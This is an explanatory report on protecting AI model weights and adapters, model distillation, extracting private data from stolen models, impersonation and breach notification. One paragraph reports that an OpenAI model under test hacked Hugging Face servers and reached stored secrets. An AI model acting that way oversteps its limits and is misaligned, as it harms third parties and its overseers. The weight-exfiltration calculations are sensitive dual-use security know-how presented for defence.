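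| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Software updates, two-step sign-in, limited permissions |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; two independent layers of security |
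| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The levels are rough. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible.

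Part of that judgement has since changed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running finished models. Such a facility would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. It might suit a government emergency service, but it would be a poor fit for a laboratory that changes its models every few weeks or a chatbot with millions of users.

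A group that includes security staff from the laboratories is working on the harder case, in which researchers also train and study models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) was published as a first draft in March. The group assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, because the group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed, but this doesn't commit either company to the standard.

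Securing the weights also doesn't protect what researchers know about how to build a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique. They recommend dividing this knowledge among teams so that few people have all of it.

### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its weights, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving them. It also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 once models can automate the work of large research teams, but as a goal for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old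 policy would have made the company pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its dated goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most items on a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much slower people would work, but the prototype did not focus on matching physical security. The company also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, though in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

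Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate large research teams as early as the start of 2027. Its own recommendation would then call for about SL4, but its main security goal is due months later and doesn't mention SL4. Anthropic reasonably withholds some details to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is between its security and its recommendation.

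### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leaks of model weights seem to have come from people who already had access, not from break-ins at the developers. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later anyone could download the weights. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model. RAND cites both leaks and counts at least one, "and arguably two", as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time.

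The clearest criminal case involves the theft of trade secrets rather than model weights. The US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files he took described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. The case shows that an insider can take confidential material from a company with a large security team, but a terabyte of weights would have been much harder to take.

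CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and store models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) adds that the AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and got into OpenAI's own systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. The break-in is a good reason for the firm not to keep a private adapter on a public hosting site, even in an account marked private, although it is not a confirmed theft of weights.

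No leading laboratory appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights in 2025 or 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major attacks by states they knew of had never become public.

### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training a new model on another model's answers. It copies some of the model's abilities but not its weights, so it requires only an account. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that models copied this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. A related attack, model extraction, works out weights from the answers. Researchers have used it to recover a model's exact final layer, which is far from a working copy of the model.

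On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

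The September advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It is more specific than the White House's April memo, which made a similar accusation against entities "principally based in China". PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claim "pure slander". That was the embassy's response to the White House, not the six companies' response to the advisory.

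The advisory is strong evidence that the companies used American models heavily, but it doesn't show how much of their own models' ability came from that use. Stopping the practice will be hard because each request can look like a normal customer's. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's spring plan would worry Chinese laboratories.

Providers can limit queries per account. They can also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, because that reasoning is especially useful for training a copy, but hiding it can fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI's software shortens long conversations. Researchers at the security company Xint used the flaw to move reasoning from one model to another.

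Copied answers can carry personal data. If a copied answer contains Priya's phone number, the number enters the new model's training file and the new model may memorise it. Mitchell and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained one model on another's generated emails.

The privacy risk depends on the model and the questions. Asking a public model thousands of programming questions will reveal little about private people, and the US agencies accuse the six companies of copying abilities, not personal records. But someone who put thousands of questions to the firm's assistant would collect the contents of the firm's mail, which would be a leak whether or not anyone trained a model on the answers.

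### Protecting the firm's adapter

The firm should aim for the basics in SL1 and SL2. RAND advises organisations at the lowest level to rely on existing security products, because a home-made system is more likely to add flaws than remove them. For the adapter, this means keeping one encrypted copy on one server and storing the key elsewhere. Employees can use the model through the assistant, but only two administrators should be able to open the adapter file. The firm should also delete old checkpoints so that the protected copy is the only one.

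SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are probably the most likely to steal the firm's model. At little cost, a small firm can add two measures from SL3, requiring both administrators to approve any download and having someone else check the access log every week. These measures won't stop the two administrators from stealing the model together.

Limits on outgoing data can help, provided they apply to the server and not the whole office. If employees ask 400 questions a day and each answer is 2 kilobytes, the server needs to send only 0.8 MB a day. With a cap of 2 MB a day, copying out an 84 MB adapter would take at least 42 days. A thief who compressed each weight from 16 bits to four would still need at least ten days, and the compression would probably reduce quality. The cap has to be set on separate equipment, because someone who controls the server could switch it off there. Backups need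 their own route, and an administrator can still walk out with a copy on a memory stick.

Confidential computing can also protect the adapter while the model runs. It makes sense if the firm rents a server anyway, but it won't help against an administrator who is allowed to download the adapter.

A *watermark* in the weights is a hidden pattern that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. It could help the firm prove where a leaked adapter came from, but it would not keep Daniel's operation secret. The firm would also need the stolen file to check for the watermark, and a former employee who queries the adapter at home has no reason to publish it.

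If a provider trains and hosts the model without letting customers download it, a thief with an employee's password can query the model but can't copy it. The firm then depends on the provider's security. The simplest protection is still to use retrieval instead of an adapter.

Ines should keep her adapter in one encrypted folder that doesn't sync to the cloud. If drafts written from a few of her old messages are good enough, she should delete the adapter.

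### Protecting a frontier model

A leading laboratory has the advantage of size. Brown and colleagues calculated how long a theft would take if an attacker had already broken into a server and hid the weights in the model's answers to fake accounts. The number of days is:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is how many bits each account receives a day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hide stolen data. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, with 200,000 fake accounts and a tenth of each answer available. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day. The table applies their formula to those figures:

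| What each account receives daily | Uncompressed | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days, 0.2% chance of success | 188 days, 83% |
| Ten pages and one image | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, 99.6% |

Compression makes such a large difference because thieves can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. The researchers shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights to about 1/14 of its size, and after repair its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9. At about 1/28 of its size, it scored 48.4, while guessing would score 25. A model of 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1/10 of its size, though it had much less repair training. The researchers suspect that very large models compress better, but they did not test how well one would work after compression. Their calculation also assumes that the chance of detection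 stays the same however fast the thief works, so the four-day figure is probably too favourable to the attacker.

The formula explains why laboratories are interested in limiting outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, no attack over its network can steal more than 10 GB. Text compresses far better than weights do, so a laboratory could compress its answers and set the limit lower without affecting customers. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and harm legitimate use. Images and audio strengthen the sceptics' case because they need much more capacity than text, but the laboratory could generate them on separate machines that don't hold the main model's weights.

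Thiergart and colleagues want the limit built into the physical connection, so that it would hold even if an attacker controlled all the software. Copying the 3.6-terabyte model out over a link of one megabit a second would take 333 days, or ten days if the model were shrunk to 1/32 of its size. Larger transfers would have to be made on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open problem.

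Limiting who can access the weights matters as much as limiting outgoing data, because insiders can steal the weights without using the network. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a laboratory has to limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. Software that lets researchers run experiments without copying the weights makes such a limit easier to adopt. The SL5 draft also requires two people for critical operations.

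Confidential computing is promising but incomplete. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of their protection. An attacker might also combine individually permitted operations to leak the weights. New chip features take years to develop, so laboratories have to ask for them now.

Changing the weights themselves has achieved less. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but it became only 3–10% harder. They also examined a scheme that keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can largely undo the rearrangement with standard mathematics, although rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder than rebuilding one layer.

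Their watermark worked better. It hides a 128-bit message, such as the time and the server, across randomly chosen weights in one layer, and takes a tenth of a second to compute. The researchers could still read the whole message after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is a short training run, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A laboratory that gave every server its own mark could find out where a leaked copy came from, which might help it fix the security flaw but would not recover the model.

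## What a thief can do, and how to respond

Suppose someone gets past these protections and copies files from the firm's server. The harm depends mainly on which files they took.

### What each stolen copy gives away

| Stolen copy | What the thief can read at once | What takes more work | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox export | Everyone's mail, including the email about Daniel's operation | Sorting 400,000 messages | These are the originals |
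| Index | Project mail | Sorting it | These are copies of the originals |
| Adapter | Nothing | Running it on the base model and extracting what it memorised | Uncertain unless the thief can check a detail elsewhere |
| Full tuned model | Nothing | The same extraction, without having to find the base model | Equally uncertain |

An adapter is nearly as useful to a thief as a complete tuned model if the base model is free to download. However, Rashid and colleagues recovered far more records after full fine-tuning than after adapter training.

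A thief who has the mailbox gains little from the adapter, since they could train a similar one on the mail. The adapter matters more if the thief took nothing else, or if the firm trained it on records it no longer has.

### What changes when a thief has the weights

A thief who runs a private copy escapes the firm's filters, logs and daily limits, and can see the model's token probabilities. Suppose the model produces Priya's home number once in a million sampled answers. An employee limited to 100 questions a day would need about 27 years to ask a million, while a thief whose rented processor generates 1,000 short answers a second would need about 17 minutes.

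The thief still has to tell the right number from the wrong ones. Comparing the tuned model's probabilities with those of the base model, which the thief can download, helps with this. If the base model gives "Daniel is having back surgery" a probability of one in 100 million and the tuned model gives it one in 100,000, the training mail may well have mentioned an operation. This isn't proof, because training on a building firm's mail could raise the probability of any sentence about back injuries.

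The firm can't find out what the thief has extracted. The thief can also keep the file for years and try new extraction methods as researchers publish them. Daniel can't change his medical history, though Priya may have a new number by then.

### Training a stolen model on its own guesses

A thief can also train the stolen model further. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this could recover private details that a model had largely stopped producing. The researchers trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron archive, then on Wikipedia text, after which the models produced fewer of the addresses. Their attack, ReGap, started after the Wikipedia training. The model guessed addresses for a list of names, and the researchers trained an adapter on the 50 guesses to which it assigned the highest probability, without checking whether they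 were right.

Across six models with 0.1 to 4 billion weights, this raised recovery of 100 target addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points. The gain was largest in GPT-2 Medium, which the researchers also used for several comparisons:

| Test on GPT-2 Medium | Recovered before | Recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses about the target people | 42% | 63% |
| Guesses about unrelated people | 42% | 57% |
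| The same adapters as in the main test, on a model that never saw the target pairs | 13% | 13% |
| Names paired with random addresses | 1% | 1% |
| After mild unlearning | 71% | 71% |
| After strong unlearning | 32% | 32% |

The same adapters did not help the model that had never been trained on the target pairs. This suggests that the attack depends on something the exposed model retained, and doesn't just improve its guesses about how companies form addresses.

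But these pairs were unusually easy to recover because the researchers had derived each name from the address, turning "alice.smith" into "Alice Smith". Even the unexposed model could guess 13 of the 100. Priya's phone number is more like the random addresses, because it can't be guessed from her name.

The results only weakly support unlearning as a defence. The mildly treated model still produced 71% of the addresses without any attack, and the researchers tried only one method on one model. Che and colleagues did recover secrets after unlearning, with a hidden cue.

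Further training can help a thief recover much more data when it uses real records. With OPT-1.3B, training on the model's guesses raised recovery from 21% to 30%, while training on 50 genuine pairs raised it to 70%. A former employee who kept some old emails would have such pairs. The firm's canary tests therefore can't establish the most a thief could recover unless the firm repeats them after further training.

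### Working out what a model was trained on

Weights also contain information about the kind of text used to train them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's to find the direction in which training moved them. The method then computes gradients for passages of public text and picks a set that would together move the weights in that direction. An adapter makes this easier for a thief because it already contains the difference between the two models.

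In one test, the tuned model sorted news stories into four topics. The researchers trained a new model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages their method picked, using labels from the tuned model. The new model sorted 80% of the stories correctly, compared with 66% for a model trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. In a second test, the passages the method picked also worked well for training, although they were hardly more similar to the real training text than random passages were.

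The method therefore finds a useful substitute for the training data but does not recover the private records. A thief might use this substitute to build a rough imitation of the firm's assistant, but would not obtain the email about Daniel. The method worked better when the real training text was among the candidates, so someone with leaked emails might be able to work out which ones the firm had used.

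### Writing as someone else

A thief may also want to impersonate one of the firm's employees in writing. If a message sounds like the director wrote it, the bookkeeper is more likely to pay the attached invoice.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could pass as a particular person in chats with people who knew them. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on individuals' message histories, which cost less than $5 in computing, and gave it a searchable memory of events from those messages. Then 114 participants held three-minute text chats with either the real person or a model, and judged which it was. They judged the tuned model to be the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 71% for the real people and 25% for the best model that relied on sample messages instead of training.

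The test included only 12 impersonated people, and most participants were computer science students in their early twenties. They also knew they might be talking to a model, so they were probably more suspicious than a bookkeeper reading an ordinary message. Even friends and siblings had trouble telling the model from the person if they rarely texted that person. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't help, but questions about current events or the person's surroundings often exposed the model. Questions about the news will work less well against a model that can search the web.

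Imitating someone from a sample of their writing, without training a model on it, seems much harder. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six recent models to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Software that measures writing style could distinguish most models' text from the reviewers' own. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied far more phrases from the samples than human authors repeat from their own work. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models prompted with samples struggle to imitate everyday writers.

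These results don't contradict those of Shi and colleagues, because neither study trained models on a person's messages, and software may detect differences that a busy coworker would miss. Copying phrases could also help a fraudster, who only needs Daniel's usual greeting and sign-off to look right.

An adapter trained on Ines's sent messages would be close to what Shi and colleagues tested, so a fraudster who stole it wouldn't have to make one, though a thief who had her mailbox could make one for a few dollars.

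### What criminals have done so far

Criminals already use language models to exploit stolen records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone who used Claude to break into networks, copy data and sort it for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The stolen records included medical files, bank details and government credentials. Claude analysed the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts, then wrote notes with threats tailored to each organisation. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more. The plans also included extorting people named in the data.

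Another criminal in the same report used Claude to analyse logs from malware that steals browser data. Claude grouped the sites each victim had visited and ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited those sites. A thief could do the same with Ines's browser history.

Thieves also steal models and demand money by threatening to publish them. In September 2026, SecurityBrief US reported on a healthcare case investigated by Google's security company, Mandiant. The attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then demanded a ransom to keep both private. SiliconANGLE reports that Mandiant handled several extortion cases in one quarter that involved stolen models, source code or prompts. Neither report mentions thieves extracting private records from a model.

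Thieves also target AI hosting companies. Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month through a cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the thieves took billing information, datasets, and secrets that give access to other systems. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they also reached AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents.

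Controlled tests show that models can personalise fraudulent emails cheaply. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent harmless test emails to about 7,700 people at a university for *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. Recipients clicked the link in 3.9% of generic emails, 10.0% of those a model had personalised from public web pages, and 24.2% of those a person had personalised. The model-personalised emails cost about three cents each, so a criminal could email 5,000 of the firm's correspondents for about $150.

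A smaller test in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between people and models. Its 101 participants were split into groups, and 54% of those sent emails by human experts clicked, as did 54% of those sent fully automated emails and 12% of those sent control emails. With groups that small, the test could easily have missed a real difference. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did not test its model-written emails on the people targeted. Participants rated the emails instead, and those ratings can't show how many people would click.

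None of these tests used stolen mail, which would probably make the fraud more convincing because a criminal could refer to a real invoice or reply within a real thread. But the tests don't show how many of the people who clicked would go on to send money.

There appears to be no public case of a criminal extracting private records from a stolen fine-tuned model, or using someone's stolen adapter to write as that person. Researchers have shown that both are feasible. Thieves have less reason to try either when they can steal the original records, so the firm should deal with stolen text and credentials first.

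### Who has to be told, and by when

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of it, where feasible |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Affected people, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| US state breach laws | Affected residents, and often the state's attorney general | Varies; California and New York allow 30 days to tell residents |
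| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | Patients and the federal health department, for breaches at health providers and insurers | 60 days at most to tell patients |
| US securities rules | Investors, if the company is listed on a stock exchange | Four working days after deciding that the incident is material |

Under the GDPR, a firm generally counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has exposed personal data. It can briefly investigate a suspicious alert first, but it can't wait until it knows everything. Weekends count towards the 72 hours it has to report the breach. The first notice can leave gaps for the firm to fill in later, and a late notice must explain the delay.

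If a provider loses the data, it must tell the firm without undue delay, and the firm then normally has 72 hours to notify the authority. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, which isn't law, would extend this to 96 hours and require the firm to notify the authority only when the risk is high.

US state laws usually protect people based on where they live, so one theft can require notices in several states. After the Fireworks break-ins, Uber filed notices covering at least 7,870 people in three states, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). The stolen data reportedly included driver's licence details.

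Most state laws apply only to certain combinations of data, such as a name with a driver's licence number or with bank details that give access to an account. Many also cover medical information. A stolen email about a faulty pump would probably not require a notice, while one about Daniel's operation might if he lived in California. The laws generally exempt encrypted data if the thief didn't get the key.

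### Whether stolen weights alone count

No court or regulator appears to have settled whether a firm must give notice when a thief takes only a tuned model, without emails or other records. Under the GDPR, the answer depends on whether the model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's regulator thinks they don't, so the theft would not be a personal data breach. The EDPB's view implies that the theft would be a breach unless the chance of extracting someone's data from the model was insignificant. If it was a breach, the firm would have to judge how much risk it created for the people concerned to decide whether notice was required.

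US state breach laws fit model weights even less well. They typically cover computerised data that includes someone's name and a listed detail, and an adapter has no such entry even if the model can produce both. Under California's consumer privacy law, AI systems can contain personal information, but the state's breach law has a separate definition that doesn't mention AI.

The firm's safest course is to notify its regulator if its own tests recover a real person's details from the stolen model. If careful tests recover nothing, it can reasonably decide that the risk is too low for a notice. The GDPR requires it to record every personal data breach, including those it doesn't report, so it should write down the tests and its reasoning. The test results may seldom determine whether a firm has to notify, because thieves often take ordinary records along with the model.

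### The firm's first three days

Suppose the firm is in the EU and has trained an adapter on employees' sent mail to draft replies. At 10:00 on a Tuesday, an administrator finds that someone used a stolen password to copy files from the assistant's server on Saturday night. The server held the project index, the adapter, a token for the shared project mailbox, and the old mailbox export, which nobody had deleted. The firm should record 10:00 as the time it became aware, which gives it until 10:00 on Friday to notify the regulator.

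1. **Tuesday morning: revoke tokens.** The administrator revokes every token on the server, including refresh tokens, and changes the stolen password. They also check the mailboxes for forwarding rules, because a thief can set one up to keep receiving mail after losing the token. They disconnect the server from the internet but don't wipe it, since the investigation will need its logs.
2. **Tuesday afternoon: change secrets.** Staff search the original mailboxes for passwords, access keys and sign-in links. They start with email and banking, then move on to client systems. If an email contains a client's password, someone phones the client that day. The firm can't wait to find out whether the thief took the export, because a thief can search it for passwords within minutes.
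3. **Wednesday morning: establish which copies left.** The administrator compares the server's outgoing traffic with the size of each file and checks the log of which files the thief opened.
4. **Wednesday afternoon: estimate what the model can reveal.** The firm looks up its canary results and then tests a locked copy of the stolen adapter for real details.
5. **Thursday morning: warn people.** The director phones Daniel and anyone else whose health, bank or identity details the thief may have. The firm then warns clients and other correspondents about fraud.
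6. **Thursday afternoon: notify the authority.** The firm sends its first notice with the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences and the steps it has taken. It also reports the theft to the police and checks whether any US state laws apply.

The traffic log may narrow down what the thief took. The project index of 200,000 emails takes up about 1.05 GB, and the adapter adds 0.08 GB. If the server sent out 1.2 GB on Saturday night, the thief could have taken both, but not a full 60 GB mailbox export. However, the text of all 400,000 emails, without attachments, could compress to less than 0.2 GB, so the thief might have taken that instead of part of the index. If the file log can't rule this out, the firm should assume that the thief has the text of every mailbox.

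Under that assumption, the adapter would be a minor concern, because the thief could read almost everything it might reveal. If the log shows that the thief never opened the export, the firm needs to test the adapter only for details in the training file that are not in the stolen index.

Suppose 2,000 such phone numbers each appeared once in training. Before release, the firm recovered none of its 300 single-copy canaries, so the same test could recover as many as 1% of these numbers, or 20. That test assumed an ordinary user, and a thief can do much more.

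Unlike the thief, the firm knows the right answers, so it can give the model the text before each number and calculate the probability of the correct digits directly. If 35 numbers have a probability above one in a million, the firm should treat them as exposed and warn those 35 people first. It can then train a copy of the adapter on 50 of its own records and repeat the calculation, because real records made recovery much easier in Li and colleagues' tests. The one-in-a-million cut-off is only a guide, because a thief who can see the probabilities can search the most likely numbers first instead of sampling at random.

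Someone should read a sample of the model's answers on health and other sensitive topics, because a paraphrase can do as much harm as the original. The firm should restrict who sees these results, or more colleagues could learn about Daniel's operation through the investigation. For the same reason, the notice to all staff should mention "health information" without naming anyone.

The warning to clients should say that criminals may quote real emails and imitate employees' writing. It should ask clients to confirm any change of bank details by phoning a number they already had, not one given in the message. Phoning works however good the imitation is, so it is more useful than advice on spotting AI-written text. The bookkeeper should follow the same rule for messages that seem to come from the director.

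Ines probably has no duty to notify a regulator, because the household exemption should cover her private records. If someone steals her laptop while it is unlocked, she should use another device to sign out of every account, revoke the assistant's access to her mailbox, and change her passwords, starting with email. She should then tell the friend who wrote about the divorce about the theft, and warn her family that a message in her style may not be from her. She should phone rather than email, because a thief who can send mail from her account could send a false warning.
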